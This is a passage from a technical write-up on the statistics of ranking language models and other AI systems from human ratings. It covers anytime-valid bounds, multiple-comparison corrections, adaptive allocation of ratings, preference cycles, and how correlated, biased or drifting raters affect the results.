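| Mixture tuned to 500 ratings | about 5,660 | about 530 | about 95 |
| Stitched formula | about 10,190 | about 1,080 | about 143 |

The average over four values and the mixture both work well when the evaluator is unsure of the margin. Each takes roughly 30 to 60 percent more ratings than a single look planned for exactly the right margin.

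### A boundary that spends too much

Any time-uniform boundary built from shares of the error level has to keep their total at or below δ, and this is easy to get wrong. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, draws repeated answers to one question from a language model until the rate of false answers is clearly below or above a limit. The paper prints the half-width

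√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

and describes it as a stitched Hoeffding bound that holds at all sample sizes. It does not. Putting this half-width into Hoeffding's inequality shows that a look at the nth answer costs an error probability of δ/log₂(2n), counting both directions. At 1, 2, 4 and 8 answers, the costs are δ, δ/2, δ/3 and δ/4. The first look uses up the whole error level, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, even for an analyst who looks only when the number of answers has doubled.

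No proof could make the formula valid, because a sharper version of the law of the iterated logarithm shows that the sample mean of fair coin tosses is certain to cross this boundary eventually. At 500 observations and an error level of 0.05, the printed formula gives a half-width of 0.077, compared with 0.091 for the valid stitched formula.

The practical harm is probably small. Mohandas stops at 40 answers per question, and Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough that the actual error rate should stay below 5 percent far beyond that point. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, and an analyst who used the same shares with the exact binomial test would lose most of the safety margin. Making the shares shrink faster fixes the problem. Howard and colleagues divide by the period's number raised to a power greater than one (1.4 in their example), which keeps the total finite, and then scale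 the shares so that they add up to δ.

### Reporting a study that stopped early

A study that stops at a boundary tends to exaggerate the preference. With λ = 0.24, a study that stops after 200 ratings has an observed win rate of at least 0.592, even if the true rate is 0.56, because a lower observed rate would not have stopped it. The ranking is still valid at the stated error level, but the observed win rate is a poor estimate of the true one. The evaluator should report the observed rate together with the interval from a confidence sequence, since that interval remains valid when the study stops.

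The evaluator may also stop for reasons unrelated to the ratings, such as a deadline or a new version of one of the systems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* that if all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, then the interval at any chosen moment is correct with at least that probability, however that moment was chosen. For the same reason, an evaluator who ends a study undecided can resume it later, as long as the new ratings continue the same process. With a fixed-sample bound, adding ratings after a disappointing result would invalidate the test.

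If the money runs out before M reaches 1/δ, the analyst may still be able to certify A. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* shows that the analyst can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and certify A if M is at least U/δ. For example, if M is 8 when the study ends and the error level is 0.05, the analyst certifies A if U is 0.4 or less. The total error probability stays within 0.05, provided the analyst draws only once. However, two analysts with identical ratings could reach different verdicts, which would be hard to defend to the developers of system B.

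### Recent uses in model evaluation

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models, mostly with automatic scoring instead of human ratings. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences for one model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' records to choose which question to ask next. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the paper's adaptive rules. Random choice is also the simplest way to keep the prompts representative when evaluating text generators.

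Other work addresses how much to bet. Khosravi and Huo average over five stakes between 3 and 50 percent of the gambler's wealth, which suit margins from 0.015 to 0.25 in forced choices. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, adjust the stake after each question to the one that would have earned the most so far, with a penalty for large bets while data are scarce. The guarantee still holds because each stake depends only on earlier results. Both papers use the method to compare many models at once.

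Wang and colleagues study programs that improve themselves by proposing edited copies and keeping a copy that scores better. In six recorded runs, a language model rewrote its own instructions over several rounds. Their sequential test decided every round correctly after reading 19.4 percent of the scores on average. Part of the saving came from predicting each score from earlier rounds and betting only on the difference between the predicted and actual scores. A cautious rule that used no predictions and assumed the worst about every unread score read 39.9 percent.

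Their guarantee also covers the whole series of rounds. Each round gets a share of the error level, and the shares add up to at most δ, as the shares for separate looks do within one study. Errors can also accumulate when a developer compares each new version of a chatbot with the current one. A time-uniform bound at 0.05 limits the probability of a false ranking to 5 percent in each comparison, but after 20 comparisons between equally good versions, the probability of at least one false ranking could be as high as 64 percent. If the developer allows the kth comparison an error level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), the probability of ever making a false ranking stays below 5 percent. The twentieth comparison then has an error level of about 0.00012, which requires about three times as many ratings as a level of 0.05.

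## Ranking more than two systems

Ten systems form 45 pairs, and each pair allows a claim in either direction, which makes 90 possible claims. Suppose people like all ten systems equally. An evaluator collects 500 separate ratings for every pair and tests each pair in both directions at an error level of 0.05. Under Hoeffding's rule, which requires 281 wins, about 25 percent of such studies would wrongly rank at least one system above another, compared with about 87 percent under the exact binomial test, which requires 273. Hoeffding's rule makes this error less often here only because the bound is loose.

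### Dividing the error level among the claims

The evaluator can divide the error level δ equally among the 90 claims, as with repeated looks, so that each claim gets δ/90. The chance that any of the claims is wrong is then at most δ, even if the results for different pairs are related, for instance because the same people rated several of them. Statisticians call this division the Bonferroni correction.

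At an error level of 0.05, the correction raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 7.5, so each pair needs 2.5 times as many ratings as a single one-sided comparison. With 500 ratings per pair, Hoeffding's rule requires 294 wins and the exact test requires 287. Our earlier result of 280 wins is too low for either, so the pair remains undecided.

The correction grows slowly. For 100 systems there are 9,900 claims, but the logarithm is only 12.2. The number of pairs grows much faster, from 45 for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100, and accounts for most of the cost of a large comparison.

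An evaluator who needs only part of the ranking can divide the error level among fewer claims. The table shows this for ten systems and a total error level of 0.05.

| Question | Claims sharing the error level | ln(claims/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of nine older systems does a new one beat? | 9 | 5.2 |
| Which system beats all the others? | 10 | 5.3 |
| What is the rank of one system, chosen in advance? | 18 | 5.9 |
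| What is the full ranking? | 90 | 7.5 |

Ten shares are enough for the second row, even though the evaluator doesn't know beforehand which system will win. Suppose the evaluator declares a winner only after certifying that it beats all nine others. Any system that is not the true winner has at least one opponent it does not beat, so declaring it the winner would require a false claim about that pair. The evaluator therefore needs to guard against at most one pair per system, which takes at most ten shares.

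The third row corresponds to a distinction that *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) draws between a set of plausible ranks for one system and sets that are correct for all systems at once. A developer who cares only about their own system can use the smaller correction, but someone who picks out an interesting system after reading the whole leaderboard needs the larger one.

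### A leader and three rivals

Suppose one system leads three rivals by margins of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, and the evaluator wants to certify all three leads with a total error level of 0.05. Each claim gets a third of that level, so the break-even formula becomes ln(60)/(2m²).

| Rival | Margin | Ratings with equal error shares | Ratings with Holm's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.20 | 51 | 51 |
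| Middle | 0.10 | 205 | 184 |
| Closest | 0.03 | 2,275 | 1,664 |
| Total | | 2,531 | about 1,900 |

If every pair gets the same number of ratings, the closest rival determines that number and the study needs 6,825 ratings in total. Stopping each pair once it is settled reduces the total by 63 percent, to 2,531. The comparison with the closest rival accounts for 90 percent of those, so eliminating the other two comparisons would save only another 256 ratings.

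To stop rating each pair separately, the evaluator needs a time-uniform bound. The figures in the table are for the process M from the previous section, with λ tuned to each margin. An evaluator who doesn't know the margins could average M over the same four values of λ as before. The three pairs then take about 69, 268 and 2,992 ratings, or 3,330 in total.

The last column of the table uses a rule that Sture Holm published in 1979. At first, the evaluator certifies a claim only when its M reaches 60, which is 3/δ. After one claim is certified, the threshold for the other two drops to 40, and after a second is certified, the threshold for the last drops to 20. To see why this is safe, suppose two of the three claims are false. The first false certification must happen while both are still open, when the threshold is at least 40. Each false claim's M has a probability of at most 1/40 of ever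 reaching 40, so the probability of certifying any false claim is at most 1/20. The same argument works for one or three false claims.

Holm's rule reduces the number of ratings here by a quarter, and the evaluator does not have to guess which comparison will be hard. An evaluator who can guess could instead divide the error level unequally in advance. Assigning 0.045 to the closest rival, 0.004 to the middle one and 0.001 to the weakest brings the total to about 2,085 ratings, but a wrong guess would make the study longer.

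Kuang and Xia found a similar concentration of effort in simulations that aimed to identify the best three of ten models. Their method chooses which models answer each question. When they reduced the accuracy gap between the third and fourth models from 0.12 to 0.015, the average number of answers needed rose from 716 to 26,156. At the smaller gap, the method used only about 2.2 models per question, so nearly all the work went into separating two models.

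### Partial orders, rank intervals and tiers

After 256 ratings in the example, the leader has typically beaten two rivals and the third comparison is undecided, so the evaluator can already report that the leader ranks first or second. A study that stops before settling every pair gives a partial order, in which some pairs of systems are ranked and others are not.

Suppose we compare five systems and certify that A beats C, D and E, that B beats D and E, and that C beats E. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems certified to beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number it is certified to beat.

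| System | Certainly above it | Certainly below it | Rank interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | C, D, E | 1–2 | 1 |
| B | none | D, E | 1–3 | 1 |
| C | A | E | 2–4 | 2 |
| D | A, B | none | 3–5 | 2 |
| E | A, B, C | none | 4–5 | 3 |

The intervals require no further share of the error level. If all the certified pairs are correct, so are the intervals.

Khosravi and Huo define a system's tier by the longest chain of certified wins above it. E is in the third tier because A beats C and C beats E. A system in tier 3 has a true rank of 3 or worse, but the tier number implies nothing more. B is in a higher tier than C, although the study did not settle which is better. A system with very few ratings is also placed in the first tier, because no other system has been certified as better.

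LMArena, which runs the Arena leaderboard, made a related mistake when it published only the best rank in each model's range of possible ranks. This favoured models with uncertain scores. It then began to show the whole range. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three versions of Claude could each have ranked first, although Gemini had the highest estimated score.

LMArena counts two models as tied when their ranges overlap, which can discard a certified result. In the table, the intervals for A and C both include rank 2, yet the study certified that A beats C. A report should publish the list of certified pairs along with the intervals, so that readers can look up the two systems they want to compare.

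### Testing whole orderings

Bonferroni's correction guards against combinations of errors that cannot occur together. If A and B have equal average scores, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. Khosravi and Huo use such logical links to certify more pairs from the same data.

The method starts by listing every possible ordering of the systems, including ties. Three systems have 13 orderings. For each directed claim, such as "A is better than B", an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the claim after every item, as in the earlier betting tests. If an ordering is true, the claims that contradict it are false, and the gamblers who bet on them should not win much money. The method discards an ordering once the average wealth of those gamblers reaches 1/δ. It certifies a claim when every remaining ordering agrees with it. Statisticians call this closed testing.

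Suppose δ is 0.05, the gamblers betting that A beats B and that A beats C have 85 dollars each, and the other four have almost nothing. Bonferroni's correction requires 6/0.05, or 120 dollars, for any single claim, so it certifies neither. Closed testing certifies both. If all three systems were equal, all six claims would be false, but this case is rejected because the six gamblers average about 28 dollars, which is above the limit of 20. To certify "A beats B", the hardest ordering to reject is the one that ties A with B and puts both above C. It makes four claims false, and the gamblers betting on those four average 85/4, or about 21 dollars, which is just above the limit.

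With probability at least 1 − δ, the true ordering is never eliminated, so the evaluator can check the results after every item. Listing all orderings is practical only up to about eight systems, which have 545,835 possible orderings. For larger groups, Khosravi and Huo give a shortcut that certifies at least as many pairs as Bonferroni's correction with the same wealths.

In tests on recorded answers to exam-style questions, the method certified half of the true differences among the twenty best models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after half the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it certified almost none at that point and 82 percent by the end. A less demanding goal required much less data. The method established whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three using only 6.2 percent of the full MMLU evaluation, because most models were far from the boundary.

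For evaluators who want only the top few systems, Kuang and Xia test each possible top group directly. Each test can use the whole error level, because the method can give a wrong answer only by rejecting the one correct group. In experiments with 15 models, their method needed 41 to 47 percent fewer questions than Khosravi and Huo's to identify the top five.

Both methods compare average scores on shared items, so each item needs a separate score for every system still in the comparison or, in Kuang and Xia's method, every system selected for that item. People can supply these scores by rating several outputs for the same prompt together, as in the *Contrastive ESA* protocol of Zouhar and colleagues. Separate forced choices between pairs don't supply them, because each choice involves only two systems and scores neither individually.

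*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SERPANT, a method for forced choices. It keeps a separate betting test for each directed claim and uses past results to choose the next pair, as in a tournament. Khosravi and Huo explain that it uses Bonferroni's correction, so with ten systems and an error level of 0.05 a gambler must reach 1,800 dollars. The guarantee covers adaptive choice of pairs and stopping at any time.

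SERPANT also fills in missing comparisons by transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, it counts A as beating C. This step is always correct for average scores, but it is an assumption for win rates, and people's preferences can violate it.

### From Hoeffding races to duelling bandits

In the early 1990s, Oded Maron and Andrew Moore used Hoeffding's inequality to choose among many prediction models in what they called Hoeffding races. All the models predict the same test points, one at a time. After each point, the inequality gives an interval for every model's average error. The method discards a model when the lowest error in its interval is above the highest error in another model's interval. This removes poor models early and leaves the remaining computing time for models close to the best.

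A race of this kind works when each system has its own score. With forced choices, the evaluator must decide which two systems to compare next. Researchers call this a duelling bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. In a bandit problem, the player learns about the machines by playing them and must balance trying uncertain ones against concentrating on good ones. In the duelling version, each play compares two machines and reveals only which one won.

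Finding the best system this way can take far fewer comparisons than ranking all of them. One certified loss is enough to rule a system out, so an evaluator who happens to choose the right pairs can find the best of ten systems with nine decisive comparisons instead of 45. A good algorithm is designed to get close to that number without knowing the right pairs in advance.

In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) tested 13 duelling-bandit algorithms on 13 collections of human judgements. The tasks included translation, summarisation and grammar correction, and each collection covered 7 to 28 systems. They replayed the recorded judgements 200 times for each algorithm and measured after how many ratings it named the correct winner in at least 190 runs.

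The best algorithm, RMED, needed 80 percent fewer ratings on average than dividing them equally among all pairs. The saving depended heavily on the collection:

| Collection | Systems | Equal allocation | RMED | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaBank, paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 97% |
| WMT 2016, Turkish to English | 9 | 19,479 | 2,028 | 90% |
| WMT 2015, Finnish to English | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 40% |

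The number of ratings needed grew with the square of the number of systems under equal allocation, but roughly linearly under RMED. Some of the other algorithms did worse than equal allocation. On the Finnish translations, for example, two of the seven best algorithms needed about 5,000 ratings. The algorithms also worked when several people rated at once and their answers arrived late, which matters for a real study.

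These numbers come from replaying existing human judgements. ParaBank has only 151,148 of them, so a run that used 825,211 must have reused many. More importantly, the researchers already knew the winner and could see when an algorithm had become reliable. An evaluator in a live study would not know whether that had happened after 2,000 ratings or 20,000.

### Giving the best systems more ratings

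In the most recent large test of adaptive allocation, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) replayed 37 WMT translation campaigns from 2023 to 2025, each covering one language pair in one year, in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. The campaigns averaged 15 systems and 570 items each, with about 290,000 human evaluations in total. People had scored each translation on its own.

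In the main method, raters first score five items from every system. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a system at random and shows its next translation to a rater. The probability of picking a system is inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader is picked twice as often as the system in second place. With 15 systems, the leader receives about 30 percent of the ratings and the last system 2 percent. Equal allocation would give each about 7 percent.

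The team measured success by a weighted rank correlation between the ranking from a partial budget and the ranking from all the data. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely. Mistakes near the top count most, because each pair's weight is one over the product of the two squared ranks. Averaged over campaigns and budgets, rank-based sampling scored 0.951, the same as an idealised algorithm that had access to the full results before each choice. Equal allocation scored 0.924.

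The measure depends almost entirely on the top two or three places, so even a gap of 0.027 can matter. In a ranking of 15, swapping the first two systems lowers the score from 1 to about 0.29, while swapping the last two lowers it by less than 0.0001. If every mistake were a swap of the first two, a score of 0.924 would correspond to mistakes in about 11 percent of runs, and 0.951 to mistakes in about 7 percent.

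The choice of measure also favours the method. Zouhar and colleagues prove that, if all systems' scores are equally variable, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to the square root of the weights in the measure. If the weights are one over the squared rank, the best probabilities are therefore proportional to one over the rank. If all positions matter equally, equal allocation is best, so an evaluator has to decide which positions matter before choosing an algorithm.

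The order of the items mattered. When the easiest items came first and the algorithm ranked systems by their plain averages, rank-based sampling fell from 0.951 to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal allocation. An algorithm that permanently drops the worst systems at scheduled points fell from 0.949 to 0.749.

A leading system receives more ratings, so it reaches the difficult items sooner. Suppose A averages 90 points on the first 100 items and B averages 88. The algorithm then gives A 200 harder items, on which A averages 75. A's overall average is now 80, so B appears to be ahead even though A scored higher on the items they share.

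Zouhar and colleagues corrected for this with a model that treats each score as the system's quality plus the item's difficulty, and used it to fill in the missing scores. With the easiest items first, the correction raised rank-based sampling to 0.903, well below the 0.950 it achieved in random order, because easy items separate systems poorly and no adjustment can supply the missing information. Putting difficult items first and accounting for the time they took to rate gave 0.962 with the correction, slightly better than random order.

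In a forced choice, both systems face the same item, so neither can gain an advantage by getting easier items. But if all the English prompts come first, an elimination rule may drop a system that would have won on the other languages. Shuffling the prompts avoids this and requires no model.

WMT used dynamic sampling in its live human evaluation in 2026, according to Zouhar and colleagues. In its published plan, WMT (2026) said people would rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, instead of dropping weak systems based on automatic metrics. WMT told participants in a related task that the sampling would include weaker systems "less and less" as ratings accumulated. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

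This design avoids screening by automatic metrics, which disagreed badly with human raters in 2025, but it makes the lower part of the ranking less precise. If ratings are inversely proportional to rank, the last of 15 systems gets one fifteenth as many as the first, and the uncertainty around its score is almost four times as large. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that raters may become stricter during a study as they see more and more good translations.

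### Spending a budget well and certifying a ranking

The translation study and the duelling-bandit study measured how often an algorithm gives the right answer for a given number of ratings, but that frequency is not enough to certify a ranking.

In the four-system example, with a margin of 0.03, the better system is ahead in 95 percent of studies after about 750 ratings, and by Mohankumar and Khapra's measure the comparison is then finished. Certifying the result takes at least 1,664 ratings at break-even, even with Holm's rule. Most of the extra ratings are needed because the margin is unknown. If the two systems were equally good, an algorithm that always names a winner would still name one, while a certifying rule would usually leave the pair undecided.

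A certifying rule may therefore never finish. Kuang and Xia prove that if two systems are exactly tied at the boundary of the top group, any method that keeps its error level at δ for every positive gap will run forever with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For δ = 0.05, that probability is at least 90 percent. A study that uses such a method needs a maximum budget and a plan for reporting an unfinished ranking, for example as rank intervals.

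When only one system's position matters, a tie between other systems need not delay the result. If a developer wants to know whether their system is in the top three, and it is clearly first, the evaluator can stop without deciding which system is third. Kuang and Xia show that the expected number of ratings needed to answer this narrower question stays bounded even as the number needed to identify the whole top group grows without limit.

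An evaluator can combine the two aims by using an adaptive algorithm to choose the pairs and a time-uniform test for each pair to decide what to certify. The algorithm may use all earlier ratings, as long as it chooses the next pair before anyone rates it and draws the prompt at random. A poor choice of pairs then wastes ratings but does not raise the error rate.

An elimination rule tends to drop a system just after a run of bad luck, and the system then receives no more ratings that could correct its win rate. Its final win rate therefore understates its quality on average. Similarly, when a study stops early because one system is ahead, that system's win rate overstates its quality on average.

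### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose three equally large groups of people compare systems A, B and C. The first group prefers A to B and B to C. The second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Each person has a consistent order, but two thirds of all people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A respectively, so no system beats both of the others.

Each margin in this cycle is about 0.17, so fewer than 100 ratings per pair would usually reveal the cycle. More ratings only make it clearer. Mohankumar and Khapra define the winner as the system that beats every other one, and no system here does. Their alternative measure, the Copeland score, is the share of opponents that a system beats, which is one half for all three.

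A Bradley–Terry model, like the one behind Arena's scores, gives each system a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each pair has the same number of ratings and the preferences are equally strong, the model gives all three systems the same score and predicts a win rate of 0.50 for every pair. A leaderboard would then show a three-way tie, even if people distinguish the systems easily.

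When some pairs are rated more often than others, the model's ranking depends on which pairs those are. Suppose the evaluator compares A with B 1,000 times and each of the other pairs 100 times, with the same two-thirds preferences. The fitted scores put A first, C second and B third, with A 102 points above B on Arena's scale. The model predicts that A beats C 57 percent of the time, but C wins 67 percent of those comparisons. If the evaluator had compared B with C most often instead, B would have come first. An adaptive algorithm changes how often each pair is compared, so it can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change.

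A single scale has a practical advantage when it fits, because ratings of A against B and of B against C then also provide information about A against C. A large leaderboard can therefore rank models that have rarely been compared directly. The evaluator can check the fit by comparing the scale's predictions with the direct results for each pair. In the example, the scale predicted that A would win about 57 of its 100 comparisons with C, but A won only 33, a gap of almost five standard deviations.

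An evaluator may certify a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the comparisons use average scores, a cycle is logically impossible, so at least one certified claim must be false, and Khosravi and Huo advise reporting the error. If they use win rates, all three claims can be true. *Principled Zero-shot Ranking Agents with Tournament Graphs*, which has language models rank documents, merges the members of a cycle into one tied group and arranges the groups in tiers. This would also work for human ratings if the report states that the tie represents a cycle rather than a lack of evidence.

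Separate rankings for different users or prompts may be more useful. In the example, each group has a clear favourite, and a company that could tell the groups apart would serve each a different system. Avelar Menendez and colleagues allow scores to vary with the prompt, which can reveal such differences when they depend on the subject of the question. Their model still places all systems on one scale for any given prompt, so it would not capture a cycle that arises when people disagree about the same answers.

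## Checking that the ratings meet the bound's conditions

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent ratings, and a ranking claim applies only to the people and prompts that the ratings represent. A study can violate either condition without the total number of wins showing it, so the evaluator has to check each one separately.

### When one person gives many ratings

Suppose 20 people give 50 ratings each, and A wins 560 of the 1,000. If the ratings were independent, the half-width at an error level of 0.05 would be 0.039 and the analyst would certify A. But someone who likes A's chatty style will choose A repeatedly, so a second rating from that person adds less information than a rating from someone new.

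Let ρ be the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If each person gives k ratings, the n ratings measure the win rate about as precisely as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With k = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the 1,000 ratings carry the information of about 290. Using 290 in the formula for the half-width gives 0.072, which leaves the comparison undecided.

An analyst who ignores the correlation makes errors more often than the error level allows. If people have no preference on average, the analyst would wrongly certify A in 9 to 10 percent of such studies with Hoeffding's rule, and in about 18 percent with the exact binomial test.

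More ratings from the same 20 people would help little. At ρ = 0.05, they can never provide more information than 20/0.05, or 400, independent ratings. Unequal workloads reduce the effective number further. If one person supplies 500 of the 1,000 ratings and the other 19 share the rest, it falls to about 71. Hiring more people and collecting fewer ratings from each would raise it, as the table shows for 1,000 ratings at ρ = 0.05. The table's last column treats each person's average as a single observation, which avoids any assumption about ρ.

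| Raters | Ratings each | Effective number | Half-width from personal averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 290 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 20 | 513 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 10 | 690 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 2 | 952 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.039 |

The correlation widens the spread of the personal averages, where each person's average is the share of their ratings that favour A. If all 20 people had the same win rate near one half, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. At ρ = 0.05 it is about 0.13. However, 20 people are too few to measure ρ well. An observed standard deviation of 0.13 is compatible with any ρ from about 0.02 to 0.13, which puts the effective number of ratings between about 135 and 500.

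Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the personal averages, because they lie between 0 and 1 and different people's averages are independent. With 20 averages, the half-width is √(ln(20)/40), or 0.27, so the analyst could certify A only if the mean of the averages exceeded 0.77, which happens in few real comparisons.

A betting test like the earlier ones does better and needs no further assumptions. Each person multiplies the gambler's wealth by twice that person's average, so the game is fair if people have no preference. With a spread of 0.13, one dollar grows to the required 20 when the mean is about 0.60.

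Student's t-distribution gives a narrower interval still, with a half-width of about 0.05 in this example. Gladkoff, Han and Nenadic (2023), in *Student's t-Distribution*, recommend it for translation scores from as few as two raters. In their example, scores of 76.85 and 81.99 out of 100 gave an 80 percent interval from 71.5 to 87.3. The method assumes that raters' scores follow a normal distribution, and scores from two raters, or even 20, are too few to confirm this.

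All three methods need each rater to judge a separate random set of prompts. If the 20 people all saw the same 50 prompts, the result would apply only to those 50.

### Repeated prompts, and what Arena data can't show

Ratings of the same prompt also tend to agree, because one output may be clearly better. Lee looked for this effect in the Chatbot Arena votes by comparing ordinary standard errors with standard errors that allow any correlation within a prompt. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

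The ratio could hardly have been different, because only one prompt in the dataset had two votes on the same pair of models. The check therefore shows that Arena rarely reuses prompts, but not that ratings of a reused prompt would be independent. It also doesn't measure how much one person's votes resemble each other, because it grouped votes by prompt, not by visitor. An evaluator who hires 20 people to judge a fixed test set can't use it to rule out correlation between ratings of the same prompt or ratings by the same person.

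Lee also calculated a worst case in which every pair of ratings has the same correlation, as if one person had judged everything. At a margin of 0.05, a study that needs 1,051 independent ratings would need 1,174 if the correlation were 0.0001. If it were 0.001, no number of ratings would be enough, because they could never provide more information than 1,000 independent ratings.

The French arena Compar:IA has a related gap, because its published data don't identify users. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 of its votes. They could resample whole weeks to allow for changes over time, but they couldn't test whether a few frequent visitors had an outsized influence.

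### Who rates, and whose ratings count

Hoeffding's bound does not correct for recruiting the wrong raters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts who judged the same pairs of outputs. On the 2,885 pairs where ratings were unanimous within each group, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Most of these reversals cancelled out, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

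The cancellation depended on how far apart the models were. Switching groups changed a model's win rate with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, though some of that is sampling noise. Two models 0.8 points apart had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that a ten-model leaderboard spread over the same range would have an 86 percent chance of at least one change in order.

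A small panel may also be unrepresentative by chance. If 60 percent of people lean towards A, about a third of random five-person panels will have a majority that leans towards B. People often differ strongly over open-ended prompts, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* when they had 25 people judge each pair of answers to prompts such as requests for a metaphor.

Excluding raters after seeing the results introduces a different error. Suppose 20 people give 25 ratings each and A wins 272 of 500, which leaves the comparison undecided. The analyst then notices that one person worked very fast and chose A only 6 times. Without that person, A has 266 wins in 475, or 0.56. The lower limit rises to 0.504, so the analyst certifies A.

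The reason for the exclusion may be sound, but the analyst might not have looked for it if the fast rater had favoured A. If people have no preference and the analyst can drop the rater least favourable to A, A passes the exact test at the 0.05 level in about 11 percent of studies. The evaluator can prevent this by setting exclusion rules before collecting ratings, such as a minimum reading time or a limit on failed attention checks, and having them applied by someone who can't see which system won.

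*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) illustrates how hard such judgements are. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one fast rater, partly because this person read professionally and worked at a steady pace. They also recalculated the win rate with each person left out in turn. This check is useful because one person in seven can shift the win rate by up to 0.14, but it can't show what seven other people would have preferred.

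### Position, fatigue and changing standards

Some raters favour an output because of where it appears. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a set of human preferences for training language models, raters chose the second response more often than the first by 5.1 percentage points. They may have remembered the later response better, or positions may have been assigned unevenly, with stronger models supplying more of the second responses. The data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

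If A always appeared second, a preference of that size would give it a margin of about 0.026 over an identical system, which is more than the gap between the top two models on Arena. Randomising the position for each item removes the advantage, because A loses as much when it comes first as it gains when it comes second. Compar:IA's votes show no such problem, since the first model won 49.94 percent of them.

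Randomisation doesn't recover the information lost to careless ratings. If a fifth of ratings depend only on position, the margin shrinks by a fifth and the study needs about 1.56 times as many ratings. To measure how often position affects ratings, the evaluator can repeat some items with the outputs swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, did this for 10 percent of its comparisons and found that people gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time. The repeats shouldn't be included in the bound's sample size, since they aren't independent of the original ratings.

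Fatigue can show up as long runs of the same answer. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled text in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, and agreement fell most steeply at the same time. When raters must choose between two texts in random positions, an attentive rater's runs of "left" or "right" should average about two. Much longer runs suggest the rater has stopped reading.

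Raters' standards may also drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) asked two people to mark annoying phrasing in research papers, and included 80 hidden repeats. The first person gave 61 of the repeats the same label both times, and the second gave 67. The second person's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of papers rose from 5.6 to 10.0 percent between batches labelled on different days. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected every group of papers about equally, so it distorted comparisons between groups less than it distorted the absolute rates.

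Forced choices are less vulnerable to drift than separate scores because a rater who becomes stricter is stricter with both outputs. But if the raters come to prefer short answers halfway through, the win rate changes, and random order only keeps any type of prompt from falling mainly in one half. Each rater should have a separate random order, as in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), so that they don't all reach the same items when tired. Biased item order causes more problems when an algorithm drops systems during the study.

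Comparisons over months are harder, because the staff may change as well. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) advises giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on every batch, so that the analyst can estimate how strict each rater is. This can't reveal a drift that all raters share, because it looks exactly like a change in the system. Rating the old and new versions side by side in the same week avoids this problem.

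### When people reward length and style

A bound can be correct even when raters' preferences are a poor guide to quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The document intended to be better was also longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons. The researchers then kept the excellent documents, generated longer versions of the weaker ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The share who preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

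At that rate, fewer than 400 independent ratings would be enough for Hoeffding's rule to certify the documents that were meant to be worse. More ratings would only make the result look more secure. Still, the lawyers may have had good reasons for their choices, since a longer document can contain more useful analysis. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, length would account for about two thirds of the original preference, and the excellent documents would keep an advantage of 7 points (95 percent interval 0.7 to 13.2).

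Zilinskas and colleagues found related patterns without running an experiment. Among otherwise evenly matched answers, those with one standard deviation more bold text had a win rate of about 0.526, and those with one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary had a win rate of about 0.539. When they adjusted for all the features they measured, including length, 36 of 116 models moved ten or more places in the ranking.

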